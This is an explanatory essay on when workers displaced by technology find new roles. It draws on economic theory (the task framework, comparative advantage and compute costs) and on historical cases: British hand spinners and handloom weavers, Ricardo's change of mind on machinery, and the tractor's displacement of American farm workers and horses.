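# When displaced workers find new roles and when they do not

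## What it means for displaced workers to find new roles

Job displacement means losing a job because employers will no longer pay people the going wage for the work, rather than because of anything the worker did. A machine or a foreign supplier may do the work for less. Reabsorption means that displaced workers, or the people who would have followed them into the trade, move into other paid work. Economists have argued since the early factories of the Industrial Revolution about how much workers can count on reabsorption.

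In *The Past and Future of Work*, a survey of historical research on technology and labour, Schneider and Vipond (2023) find that new technology has come with more new jobs than lost ones over the last two hundred years. They add that some workers still became unemployed or saw their skills lose value, and that the shocks may have entrenched disadvantage in particular places and across generations. A net gain in jobs over two centuries is little help to someone with twenty working years left. Artificial intelligence has revived the old worry about job losses because its developers aim to replace human cognition at work, whereas the machines of 1750 to 1850 replaced muscle and dexterity. Schneider and Vipond think that earlier period may be the only precedent on a comparable scale.

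### Incumbents, entrants and places

Whether a shock ended well depends on whether one follows incumbents, entrants or places. Incumbents held the jobs when the shock came. Entrants reach working age, or arrive, afterwards, and would once have taken those jobs. A place that depended on the work can recover even if its incumbents do not, since it can regain every job it lost and fill them all with different people.

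In *Places versus People*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed American local labour markets and individual workers after imports from China surged in the 2000s. After 2010, the affected areas gained back more jobs than they had lost, although the share of the population in work stayed low. Young adults, and immigrants taking their first American jobs, accounted for almost all of the rebound. Most of the workers employed there before the surge stayed in the same towns and in the labour market, but did not recover their lost earnings. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross found a similar pattern a few generations earlier, when American telephone operators' work was automated. Later cohorts of young women were employed at the same rate as before, but the operators themselves were more likely to end up in lower-paid work or none.

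An employer that keeps its existing staff but stops hiring protects those workers and shuts out new entrants. Workers who move away may do well while the town they left loses population.

The unemployment rate is a poor guide to how displaced workers fare, because it measures only the share of the labour force that has no job and is looking for one. Suppose a town has a labour force of 1,000, of whom 50 are unemployed, a rate of 5 percent. A plant closes and 100 people lose jobs that paid $30 an hour. Seventy of them take jobs at $18 and thirty give up looking. The labour force is now 970, of whom 50 are unemployed, so the rate rises only to 5.2 percent, even though the displaced workers' combined hourly pay has fallen by 58 percent. The employment-to-population ratio, which is the share of all adults with a job, would fall because thirty people no longer work, but it would not reflect the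 pay cut that the other seventy took.

Researchers have to trace the same people for years to see what became of incumbents, and they may have to wait a generation to see what became of entrants. This is one reason Schneider and Vipond give for studying old cases. The historical record covers whole cycles of labour-replacing technology, whereas the effects of recent inventions are incomplete and hard to separate from those of offshoring.

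### Displacement, productivity and new work

Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Yale have built a framework that analyses these shocks in terms of tasks instead of jobs. In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) give the example of a smartphone. Someone or something has to design it, make the chip and the screen, assemble the parts, check the quality, manage the stock and sell the phone. For each task, a firm chooses among kinds of workers and machines, and new technology affects pay largely by changing those choices.

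When a machine takes over tasks that people used to do, firms need fewer people for each unit they produce. On its own, this displacement effect lowers the demand for labour, and it always lowers the labour share, the part of the value produced that goes to workers.

Automation also cuts costs, which increases demand for labour. This is called the productivity effect. Customers buy more of the cheaper product, so the firm needs more people in the tasks it has not automated. Customers may also have money left over to spend elsewhere, which leads other industries to hire. The size of the effect depends on how much the machine saves. A machine only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces can put many of them out of work while saving the rest of the economy very little.

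The remaining force is new work, meaning tasks or occupations that did not exist before and that need people, such as programming and computer-assisted design. In the framework, new tasks for people raise both wages and the labour share. This is why Acemoglu and Restrepo (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2019) treated new tasks as the main counterweight to automation. They attributed the slow growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth.

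Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo have since measured the effects of two of these forces, automation and new tasks. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race and whether they were born in the United States, and compared how the groups' wages and hours changed between 1980 and 2016. In a group that lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, wages fell 12 percent relative to other groups and hours worked per person fell 8.2 percent. Ten percent more new tasks was associated with 8.5 percent higher relative wages and 26 percent higher hours. Together, automation and new tasks accounted for 67 to 84 percent of the change in the wage structure across groups.

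These estimates are relative, so a group could fall 12 percent behind the others and still have been better off in 2016 than in 1980 if productivity growth lifted everyone enough. They also describe groups rather than individuals. Few people aged 30 in 1980 were still working in 2016, and those who were had moved into older age groups, so the figures mix incumbents with entrants and cannot show how any one displaced worker fared.

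The harm also spreads to people whose tasks machines can't do. Displaced workers compete for other work they can do, which pushes down the pay of those already doing it. Acemoglu and colleagues call these ripple effects. For example, a welder who is replaced by a robot and applies for warehouse work passes part of the loss on to warehouse workers.

### Substitutes, complements and how much more people buy

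One input is a substitute for another if it can take the other's place, so that a fall in its price lowers demand for the other. It is a complement if it makes the other more valuable. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, give self-checkout machines as an example of a substitute for cashiers and autopilot as an example of a complement to pilots. The relationship depends on the particular machine and job, and the next invention can reverse it. British handloom weavers gained when machines made yarn cheap, then lost their livelihoods to weaving machines (MIT Stone Center, *Industrial Revolution and AI*, 2026).

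When a machine does part of a job, the number of workers still needed depends heavily on demand elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Suppose 100 people in a workshop make 1,000 chairs a week. A new tool lets 80 people make the same 1,000, and the price of a chair drops by 10 percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, customers buy 5 percent more chairs and the workshop needs 84 people. If it is 2.5, they buy 25 percent more and all 100 people keep their jobs, and if it is higher still, the workshop needs to hire more.

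A tool can make workers better at their jobs and still leave them worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues warn against the word "augmenting" for this reason. A technology that speeds people up at tasks they already do can reduce their real wages if demand for those tasks is inelastic, meaning that buyers want little more of the product even when its price falls.

### Why pay can fall while output per worker rises

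Many economists have assumed that higher productivity leads to higher wages, a belief that Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, call the productivity bandwagon. Its weakness is that it doesn't distinguish average productivity, which is total output divided by the number of workers, from marginal productivity, which is the output one more worker would add. Employers care about marginal productivity when they decide whether to hire and what wage to offer.

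In a hypothetical warehouse, ten packers send out 1,000 parcels a day, or 100 each. An eleventh packer would add 90 parcels a day, worth $180 at $2 each. The owner then installs a packing line that sends out 1,200 parcels a day with two attendants. Output per worker rises sixfold, to 600 parcels, but a third attendant would add perhaps 20, worth $40, because the line is almost fully automatic. If most warehouses install such lines, packers will compete for jobs where an extra worker adds very little value.

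Across a whole economy, average pay is by definition output per worker multiplied by the labour share. If output per worker rises from $100,000 to $120,000 while the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent, average pay falls from $60,000 to $54,000.

In many older growth models, the average and marginal products of labour have to rise together. These models use the Cobb-Douglas formula, Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the state of technology and α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. One more worker therefore always adds (1−α) times output per worker. In the task framework, automation breaks this link because it changes labour's share, which Cobb-Douglas fixes at 1−α. Acemoglu and Johnson do allow another case in which the productivity bandwagon holds: production has constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output) and the price of machines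 does not rise as firms buy more of them. Even then, the result applies to labour as a whole, and a particular group whose tasks have been automated can still lose. A high marginal product also does not guarantee a high wage, since employers may keep the gain if workers cannot bargain.

### Comparative advantage and the price of a machine-hour

One argument for optimism, based on comparative advantage, holds even if machines become better than people at everything. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other output to do it than another producer would. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, even someone who is worse at every task.

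Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or do 20 repairs in an hour, and a worker can write 5 reports or do 4 repairs. The machine is better at both. But it writes 5 fewer reports for each repair it does, whereas the worker writes only 1.25 fewer. So the worker should do repairs. The worker's four repairs save the machine twelve minutes, in which it can write 20 reports, four times what the worker could have written in the whole hour.

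The price of having a machine do a repair limits what a worker can earn for it, because nobody will pay the worker more than that. That price depends on how much the machine costs per hour.

| | Machine-hour at $200 | Machine-hour at $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a report by machine | $2.00 | $0.01 |
| Cost of a repair by machine | $10.00 | $0.05 |
| Most a worker can earn in an hour of reports | $10.00 | $0.05 |
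| Most a worker can earn in an hour of repairs | $40.00 | $0.20 |

In both columns the worker specialises in repairs, as the theory of comparative advantage predicts, but earns at most $40 an hour in one and 20 cents in the other. An hour of the worker's labour replaces a fifth of a machine-hour, so hourly pay can never exceed a fifth of the price of a machine-hour. Someone who needs $15 an hour to live on can support themselves this way only while a machine-hour costs at least $75.

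Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a general rule for pay in an economy where computer systems can do all valuable work. A worker's wage cannot exceed the cost of the compute (chips and computing time) needed to replicate their work. Workers earn the most in tasks where their labor saves the most compute. People keep doing a task only if they do it for less than this limit; otherwise employers would automate it.

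Restrepo argues that Ricardo's original argument never required both sides to specialise. The machine can do repairs as well as reports, so its costs affect the worker's pay. A producer with enough capacity makes both goods and so sets their relative price. In the example, a repair sells for $10 as long as machines do some of the repairs. If workers can meet all the demand for repairs, competition among them drives the price down to $2.50, at which point they would earn as much writing reports. With a machine-hour at $200, the worker's pay therefore lies between $10 and $40.

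The dispute is over whether machine-hours will stay expensive. Noah Smith makes the hopeful case in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Using AI for one task means giving up the most valuable other task it could have done. If a unit of compute can produce either $1,000 of medical advice or $2,000 of engineering, it makes sense to use it for engineering and leave the medicine to a human doctor, even one who produces only $200 of advice an hour. Cheaper chips need not change this, because a richer society finds more uses for them. But Smith says good jobs for everyone are possible, not certain, and depend on a limit that constrains AI but not people. Compute is such a limit, but energy and land are not, because people need them too and AI's owners could outbid people for them. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after cars arrived, but most of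 them disappeared anyway. *On comparative advantage and AGI* also uses horses, to make the narrower point that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them, or that those jobs will pay above any given level.

### Four conditions to look for

If comparative advantage guarantees that displaced workers will have some task to do, but not that it will pay enough to live on, something else must explain why some of them recovered and others did not. Past cases can test each of four possible explanations.

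1. Is there other work that pays above the living-cost floor, the pay below which a worker cannot support themselves from work alone? A vacancy two hundred miles away, or one that demands a degree, does not count for someone who cannot move or study.

2. Does the machine raise the value of what people still do? It may do so within the same job, if demand is elastic enough, or in a neighbouring trade that uses the cheaper product.

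3. How does pay in the jobs within reach compare with the old pay? The best other job a worker could realistically get, their outside option, may clear the living-cost floor easily and still mean a permanent loss of a third of their income. Entrants, who never had the old wage, may think the same job a good one.

4. Do jobs vanish faster than people leave them and new ones open? If 5 percent of an occupation retires or quits each year and the number of jobs shrinks by 4 percent, employers need not dismiss anyone, though they will hire few entrants. If it shrinks by 20 percent, about 15 percent of the workforce must find something else every year. Most theory passes over this question, because, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, it compares the economy before a shock with the economy after it has settled, and leaves out the spells of unemployment and the mismatched skills in between.

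## Hand spinners and handloom weavers in Britain

To make cloth, spinners twist loose fibre into yarn and weavers interlace the yarn on a loom. Until about 1770, people in Britain did both by hand, mostly at home. Spinning machines then put hundreds of thousands of women out of work, but they also made yarn so cheap that handloom weaving grew into a large and well-paid trade. By the late 1840s, that trade had almost disappeared too.

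Hand spinning was work for women and children. A merchant supplied wool, flax or cotton and paid the spinner by the amount of yarn she made on her wheel. One handloom weaver could need as many as ten spinners, according to the economic historian Joyce Burnette. Humphries and Schneider (2018), in *Stranded spinsters*, write that women often stopped spinning at harvest and resumed in winter. Spinning was most common in East Anglia, the West Country, Yorkshire and Lancashire, but women spun all over the country, in remote uplands as well as in towns. The pay was low, though it mattered a good deal to the families of farm labourers, who also earned little.

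### Cheap yarn and the weavers' golden age

Spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours in the early eighteenth century, according to figures that Acemoglu and Johnson take from the historian S. D. Chapman. Samuel Crompton's mule, a machine that spun many threads at once, cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780. A mule with 100 spindles needed 1,000 hours around 1790, and power-assisted mules needed only 300 by about 1795. According to a 1794 complaint reprinted by Fordham University, twenty girls at machines did the work of 2,000 women and children. Hand spinners of cotton could not have kept their work by accepting lower piece rates. Leaving aside the cost of the machine, a hand spinner could have matched the 1780 mule on price only by working for a twenty-fifth of its operator's hourly pay.

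Weavers still worked by hand, so more yarn meant more work at the loom. In *The labour force*, a chapter of a 1969 history of the handloom weavers, Bythell points out that cotton weavers had not existed as a distinct group before the 1770s. Hand-spun cotton was rarely strong enough for the warp, the threads that run the length of the cloth, so Lancashire weavers had woven it across a linen warp. Richard Arkwright's water-frame, a water-powered spinning machine, made cotton yarn strong enough for the warp, and English weavers could now make a new product, all-cotton cloth. The law had banned such cloth until 1774, when Arkwright obtained an Act of Parliament permitting it.

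Buyers at home and abroad bought far more cotton goods as the price fell. Imports of raw cotton rose from 6.9 million pounds in 1780 to about 26 million a year in the early 1790s, and cotton goods went from 6 percent of British exports in the mid-1780s to 42 percent thirty years later. In an 1828 account excerpted in the Modern History Sourcebook, William Radcliffe recalled that by 1788 nearly all the hand spinning wheels had been put into storage and people were turning barns and outbuildings into loom-shops. The number of handloom cotton weavers in Britain rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 164,000 in 1801. The trade was easy to learn, could be practised at home and took little money to start. Acemoglu and Johnson note that many of the recruits were former spinners. Between about 1780 and 1800, the trade's golden age, a weaver reputedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

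The spinning machine therefore complemented weavers' labour. But in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, Allen argues that the weavers' golden age helped bring about its own end. Because weavers earned so much, replacing them saved mill owners more money, so the owners could profit from cruder power looms than if earnings had been low. By this argument, a machine that raises workers' earnings also gives inventors more reason to build one that replaces them.

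### Power looms and the fall in weavers' pay

Britain had an estimated 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. The employment figures below come from a 1910 series by the statistician George Henry Wood, which Acemoglu and Johnson use for both jobs and pay. Other counts of handloom weavers in the early 1830s range from 200,000 to 250,000.

| Year | Power looms | Handloom weavers | Cotton factory workers |
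|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | no count | 108,000 | 60,000 |
| 1806 | no count | 184,000 | 90,000 |
| 1813 | 2,400 | 212,000 | 107,000 |
| 1820 | 14,150 | 240,000 | 126,000 |
| 1833 | at least 100,000 | 213,000 | 208,000 |
| 1847 | no count | 53,000 | 277,000 |

Handloom weavers' pay fell long before their numbers did. A weaver earned 240 old pence (240d, or one pound) a week in 1806 but only 99d in 1820, while factory workers earned about 120d throughout. Weavers went from earning twice the factory wage to earning a fifth less. Acemoglu and Johnson estimate that, after adjusting for prices, weavers' earnings in 1820 were less than half their 1806 level and about a quarter of their golden-age peak.

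A weaver's family of six near Colne, in Lancashire, could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814, 25 shillings in 1819 and 12 shillings in 1832. Rent, loom repairs and similar expenses took more than 4 of those 12 shillings, leaving under 8 for food, clothing and everything else. Weavers also worked longer hours. By the 1830s people commonly described them as working fourteen to sixteen hours a day, six days a week.

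Some of this evidence comes from weavers who were petitioning Parliament for help and had reason to exaggerate their hardship. Weavers' output also varied, so a fall in the piece rate did not reduce every weaver's income equally. But the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond found the same decline in reports by people with no sympathy for the weavers, and nobody seriously disputes that it happened.

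The cause of the fall in weavers' pay is less clear. Most of the fall came before power looms could have done much of the weaving. In the first decade of the century a power loom was hardly faster than a handloom, though by the mid-1820s it could do up to seven and a half times as much. Even if each of the 14,150 power looms in 1820 had done the work of three handlooms, they would have matched the output of about 42,000 handloom weavers, when 240,000 were working. Piece rates for muslin, a light cotton cloth, were already dropping in Bolton soon after 1800, when almost no one wove in factories. The trade also took in another 56,000 people between 1806 and 1820. Overcrowding probably caused much of the early fall, and power looms then prevented pay from recovering. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute more of the fall to power looms than these dates support.

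Slumps made matters worse. According to the Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'*, a financial crisis in 1826 turned into a deep depression that hit cotton especially hard. Weavers in east Lancashire rose up that April. The Colne family's earnings fell from 19 shillings a week in 1825 to under 12 in 1826, and only partly recovered when trade picked up. In 1827 a parliamentary Select Committee on Emigration, in *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers and the state of Industry*, described the move from handlooms to power looms as an important change in the manufacturing districts, still in "gradual but certain progress".

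### Why the weavers stayed

By 1820 the average factory worker earned a quarter more than a handloom weaver, yet more people were weaving by hand than ever before. One reason is that power-loom factories employed only about 11,000 people that year, one for every 22 handloom weavers. Mill owners also preferred women and children, whom they could pay less and control more easily, which further reduced a grown man's chances of getting a factory job. Bythell, quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson, found that weavers were slow to leave the trade until factory work of all kinds expanded in the cotton districts from the 1820s.

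Other industries offered weavers little. Coal mining was growing, but miners earned roughly the same money wage in 1822 as in 1800. Going back to the land was probably hard, partly because enclosure had turned much common land into private farms. Bythell notes in *The problem of poverty* that in many Lancashire villages and small towns, most people worked at the loom. Weavers who looked for other work nearby therefore found their neighbours in the same position. Poor relief and private charity kept weavers from starving during the worst slumps, and may also have allowed some families to stay in the trade longer.

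Weaving was easy to enter, which had drawn people to it in good years. In bad years this kept pay down, because any employer who wanted cheaper cloth could find someone willing to learn. In the west of Scotland, weavers also faced competition from Irish immigrants, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history. Allen stresses that weavers had skills specific to their industry, which the power loom devalued. This can still fit with easy entry, since a skill may be quick to learn and yet be of no use in any other trade.

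Many historians have also pointed to the weavers' attachment to their independence. At home they set their own hours, and the family worked together. E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class*, wrote that a man who entered the mill fell in status to a servant or a "hand". David Landes thought weavers kept to the handloom out of obstinacy, because they would not give up their freedom for better pay under factory discipline. In 1820 the difference in pay was about two shillings a week, which a weaver might understandably have given up to avoid a factory.

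Few employers offered factory places around 1820, so few handloom weavers had the chance to turn one down to keep their independence. Independence explains more in the next decade, when factory weaving grew from 11,000 jobs to 56,000 and Wood's count of handloom weavers did not fall. Even this evidence is weak, because Wood gives the same round figure of 240,000 for every year he lists between 1820 and 1831, which suggests a rough estimate carried forward. At least until the late 1820s, the shortage of other work explains more of the weavers' delay in leaving the trade than their wish for independence does.

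Once the trade began to shrink, it shrank quickly, from 213,000 weavers in 1833 to 53,000 in 1847 by Wood's count, an average fall of about 9.5 percent a year. Deaths and retirements alone could hardly have reduced the workforce that fast, so many weavers must have left for something else, and few young people can have replaced them. *The Industrial Revolution* records that W. E. Hickson, who investigated the trade for a government commission in 1840, believed some of the young men were already earning better wages. There is little sign that older weavers, who had spent twenty or thirty years at the loom, were able to do the same.

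### Whether the spinners found other work

The Hammonds, writing in 1919, thought that hand spinners had adjusted much more easily than handloom weavers. Workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779 but made no further attempt to stop them. The Hammonds attributed this to growing trade, which soon absorbed anyone who lost work, mostly into weaving. Acemoglu and Johnson accept this account and contrast it with the experience of the weavers, who had no expanding trade to move into.

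Schneider, an economic historian at Cambridge, is much more pessimistic in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of a 2026 article in the journal *Past and Present*. Schneider estimates that spinning employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8 percent of Britain's population. It was probably the country's largest source of employment outside farming. In an earlier version of the research, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), Schneider estimated that spinning employed up to 20 percent of women and children, and dated the effects of losing this work from the 1780s to at least the mid-1830s.

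Nobody collected unemployment statistics in this period, so Schneider relied on more than 200 written sources that mention what work women could get. Three of them cover many places. Around 1770 Arthur Young, a writer on agriculture, toured England and collected reports from correspondents. Women could find work almost everywhere, and people were spinning in more than half of the places he gave information on. Frederick Eden's 1797 survey of the poor covered fewer places, and work was scarce or seasonal in only a handful of them. The third is a questionnaire that the Poor Law Commission sent to parishes before its 1834 report on relief for the poor.

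Of the 1,563 parishes that answered, 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women, and 14 percent reported none. Nineteen percent described the work as seasonal, but some of these parishes also reported little or irregular work, so the percentages can't be added together. Several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked.

Schneider also compared places that appear in both Young's books and the 1834 replies. Around 1770, women in all of these places had some work, and in only one place was it little or irregular. More than 40 percent of the places had spinning. By 1834, none reported spinning, half reported only little or irregular work for women, and more than 20 percent reported that women's work was seasonal. This comparison is stronger than the national percentages because it covers the same places at both dates, so a different mix of parishes cannot explain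 the change.

These sources still don't show how many women were out of work. Each reply describes a whole parish, and a parish where work was "irregular" might have had ten women short of work or two hundred. The parishes that replied may also differ from those that did not. Humphries and Schneider point out that farms growing crops were also hiring less labour during those sixty years. A village that lost both kinds of work would look the same in the 1834 replies whichever loss had done more harm. The spontaneous complaints about spinning suggest that the loss of spinning was a large part of the trouble, but they don't show how large.

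The Hammonds' account makes most sense for cotton. If ten spinners supply one weaver and machines take over nearly all the spinning, all eleven can work as weavers only if people buy about eleven times as much cloth. Few products have demand that elastic. The cotton industry eventually grew by more than that. By the early 1830s Britain imported about 300 million pounds of raw cotton a year, over forty times as much as in 1780. But cotton made up only about 1 percent of the British economy in the early 1780s, and a great many hand spinners worked with wool or flax.

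Cotton's boom did not create enough jobs to replace those lost in hand spinning. In 1820 the industry had 240,000 handloom weavers and 115,000 factory spinners. The total of 355,000 was about half the number of hand spinners in 1770, and former spinners did not fill all of these jobs. Humphries and Schneider say the additional weaving went to men in the textile districts of the North. Perhaps another 50,000 people helped the weavers, and wool and linen provided some jobs, but the population was also growing.

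Spinners' prospects depended greatly on where they lived. In 1791 the wool trade in the West Riding of Yorkshire had work for every available worker, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, and Halifax masters paid spinners high rates, partly because cotton spinning competed for labour. In Kendal, in the north-west, people complained about machine spinning at first and then stopped. At Pucklechurch, in Gloucestershire, the less skilled spinners were losing their work, and the others had to spin finer thread, which meant more work for the same money. The same book describes thousands of families in rural southern England left in great poverty as the industry moved north.

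Factories could not make up for the hand spinning work that villages had lost. Humphries and Schneider describe a mismatch between the lost work and the factory jobs in numbers, location, skills and family arrangements. Early mills needed fast rivers, so owners often built them in isolated parts of the Peak District and south-west Lancashire. Mills needed many women and children but few men, so a farm labourer's wife in Suffolk could take a mill job only if the family gave up her husband's wages or split up. Many owners employed workhouse orphans instead. Factory pay in the 1790s was about double what hand spinners had typically earned over the century, but most of the women who had lost spinning work never had access to factory jobs.

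The two accounts also deal with different generations. A woman who was 25 when the mule appeared in 1780 would have been 79 in 1834, so most of the women in the Poor Law replies were entrants, the daughters and granddaughters of cotton's first displaced spinners. Machines took over wool and flax spinning later, so some women displaced from those trades may still have been waiting for work in 1834. The Hammonds could therefore be right about many Lancashire households in the 1780s, where a loom replaced the wheel in the same cottage. But if their claim that spinners were soon absorbed is applied to all of Britain, it is hard to reconcile with the parish replies. Nobody has been able to follow individual spinners and find out how many got other work.

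Humphries and Schneider think that the loss of spinning made wives and daughters dependent on men who did not yet earn enough to keep a family. Many of these families fell back on parish relief. Some scholars argue that women chose to leave paid work in these years because they preferred housework or leisure. That may be true of some women in better-off households, but it is not a convincing explanation when parish officers report that there was no work. Because the women lived with a working man, their unemployment was easy to miss, and in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* Humphries and Schneider remark that the hand spinner is absent from a history that treats the handloom weaver as a tragic hero. Schneider adds that women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s, and thinks the loss of spinning was probably an important reason.

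### Ricardo's change of mind

Economists of the time, including David Ricardo, drew their lessons from cotton spinning, where displaced workers seemed to have found new work without much trouble. The first edition of Ricardo's *Principles of Political Economy*, in 1817, did not mention any harm to workers from machinery, and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In the third edition, in 1821, he added a chapter, "On Machinery", saying that his opinions had "undergone a considerable change".

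In the chapter's example, a capitalist has £13,000 a year to spend on wages. One year, half his men build a machine worth £7,500 while the other half produce £7,500 worth of food and other necessities. After taking his usual profit of £2,000, he has £5,500 left for wages the next year. He is no poorer, because he owns the machine and it will keep his profit up, but he can now employ fewer than half as many workers. They lose work because the owner has put the money that used to pay them into a machine, rather than because the machine takes over what they did, as in the task framework. Either way, an owner can gain from a machine that leaves workers worse off, a possibility Ricardo had earlier rejected.

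In a private letter of 1821, Ricardo went further, writing that if machines could do everything that workers did, nobody would need to hire workers at all. But he may still have expected higher productivity to lead to more saving and, in the long run, more demand for workers, according to a reading by the economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues that Acemoglu and Johnson cite.

It is uncertain why Ricardo changed his mind. The economist John Barton had made a similar argument to him in 1817, but Ricardo rejected it at the time. Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that the weavers changed his mind. Ricardo entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on a committee on the Poor Laws, where he heard plenty of evidence about people who could not live on their wages. That August, troops broke up a large demonstration for political reform in Manchester, the Peterloo Massacre, and many of the protesters' grievances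 came from handloom weaving. The timing is consistent with Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation, but no document records Ricardo saying that the weavers persuaded him.

### Weak bargaining power and the long wait for higher wages

Productivity was rising fast in the cotton mills and many mill owners grew rich, but their workers saw little of the gain. Factory pay rose from 121d a week in 1806 to 124d in 1820, but fell by about 10 percent after adjusting for prices. Across the whole cotton industry, including handloom weavers, average weekly pay fell from about 200d to 108d over the same years.

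Acemoglu and Johnson, following Thompson, attribute part of this to unequal power. The law prevented workers from bargaining together, but factory owners informally agreed not to hire anyone who had quit another employer in the area, and the authorities did not intervene. Fewer than one in ten adult men could vote before 1832. Weavers tried petitions, strikes and radical politics, but Bythell concludes that none of these preserved their position.

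Bargaining rights would probably have helped factory workers more than handloom weavers. A mill owner had a reason to settle when a strike left expensive machines idle. The weavers worked in thousands of separate cottages, and newcomers to the trade could undercut any rate the weavers agreed on. A legal union might have slowed the fall in piece rates in the 1810s, but it probably could not have kept rates up against competition from power looms in the 1830s.

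Wages elsewhere rose little or not at all, which may have made things worse for displaced workers. Economic historians agree that average real wages hardly moved before 1815 and grew steadily from the mid- or late 1830s. They disagree about the years in between, mainly because they measure prices differently. For 1815 to 1851, Gregory Clark finds a rise of 51 percent, Charles Feinstein 21 percent and Robert Allen 25 percent. Acemoglu and Johnson favour Allen's figures. The weavers' pay collapsed on any of these measures.

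There was no mass unemployment across the economy in these decades, and other industries did take on workers, but they paid badly. Pay began to improve with the railways in the 1830s, and after about 1850 manufacturers needed growing numbers of people in design, repair, maintenance and clerical work, much of it new. Workers were also gaining the vote and the right to organise. A weaver who was 20 in 1806, when the trade still paid a pound a week, would have been 64 in 1850.

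## How tractors displaced farm workers and farm horses

In 1900, agriculture employed 41 percent of American workers and used 21.6 million work animals. By 2000, it employed 1.9 percent of workers and used hardly any animals. The same machines, above all the tractor, took over work from people and animals. There was almost no other work for horses, and their numbers collapsed. Most farm families eventually found work elsewhere in the growing economy, though some of the people who lost farm jobs never found other work.

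Dimitri, Effland and Conklin compiled the figures below for the US Department of Agriculture in *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (2005).

| Year | Share of workers in agriculture | Work animals on farms | Tractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 41% | 21.6 million | none |
| 1930 | 21.5% | 18.7 million | 920,000 |
| 1945 | 16% | 11.6 million | 2.4 million |
| 1960 | no figure | 3 million | 4.7 million |
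| 1970 | 4% | no count | no figure |
| 2000 | 1.9% | no count | about 5 million |

The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked in 1918, between the first two rows. Counting young animals, it fell from 26.7 million that year to fewer than 3 million by 1960, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). The paper's estimates also imply that farm employment fell from about 13.4 million people in 1910 to 7.1 million in 1960. The decline has since levelled off. In 2022 farms provided about 2.6 million jobs, or 1.2 percent of the American total, according to *Agriculture and its related industries provide 10.4 percent of U.S. employment* (Kassel, 2023).

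### What tractors could do, and when

The first petrol tractors were enormous, and they could plough but not weed between rows of growing crops. Smaller models appeared in 1913, and in 1917 Henry Ford brought out the mass-produced Fordson. He cut its price from $625 to $395 in January 1922. The Farmall of 1924 was the first general-purpose tractor that could work among row crops. Rubber tyres, which manufacturers introduced in 1932, let tractors take over hauling as well. Tractors supplied 11 percent of the pulling power on American farms in 1920, 65 percent in 1940 and 97 percent in 1960.

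By 1944, according to government estimates that Olmstead and Rhode cite, tractors were saving about 1.7 billion hours of labour a year compared with 1917–1921, the equivalent of 850,000 workers. Almost half of the saving came from no longer having to look after horses and mules. By 1960 the saving had reached at least 3.4 billion hours a year, or 1.7 million workers, which is a little over a quarter of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Combine harvesters, cotton pickers, lorries, chemicals and better seed account for much of the rest, but it is hard to separate their effects from those of tractors because many of the new harvesting machines needed a tractor to pull or power them.

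Cheaper food did not set off a boom like the one in cotton cloth, because people do not eat twice as much when food costs half as much. Tractors also increased the food supply by replacing animals that had to be fed. A working horse ate the produce of about three acres a year, and in 1915 feeding American horses and mules took 93 million acres of cropland. By 1960 it took only 5 million. Farmers used the freed land to grow food for people, and Olmstead and Rhode think this almost certainly pushed down crop and livestock prices and added to the farm distress of the 1920s and 1930s.

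### How people left farming

The new jobs had to come from outside agriculture. As food took a smaller part of family budgets, people spent more on manufactured goods and services, and the firms that supplied them hired workers. Some farm families took the new jobs without moving. In 1930 about 30 percent of farmers did some work off the farm, and by 2002, 93 percent of farm households had some off-farm income. Dimitri and colleagues find that farm households once earned less than the national average but earned nearly $8,000 more than it in 2002. That comparison makes the transition look somewhat better than it was, because it leaves out every family that had given up its farm.

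Agriculture's share of the workforce shrank by about 2 percent a year between 1900 and 1930. The number of farm jobs fell more slowly than that, because the total workforce was growing. If people work for 45 years, about 2 percent of an evenly aged workforce retires each year, so farms as a whole could have shrunk at this rate without dismissing anyone. Between 1945 and 1970 the share fell by more than 5 percent a year, from 16 percent to 4 percent. Even if the American workforce had grown by half in those years, farm jobs would have disappeared at nearly 4 percent a year. That is faster than workers retire, so many people must have left farming mid-career.

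Displaced farm workers were fortunate that farm employment fell fastest during the long boom after the Second World War. In the 1930s, there had been few other jobs to leave for. Early in the Depression, some people even moved to farms as a kind of informal insurance, according to Boone and Wilse-Samson's *Structural Change and Internal Labor Migration*.

An occupation can shrink because the people in it leave or because young people stop joining it. In *The Human Side of Structural Transformation*, Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2021) separated these two causes by grouping men by year of birth. Their data covered men aged 25 to 59 in 52 countries, mostly since 1960. If men born in 1940 are less likely to be farming in 1990 than they were in 1970, some of them have switched. If men born in 1960 are less likely to be farming in 1990 than the older men are, more of the younger men have gone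 into other work from the start.

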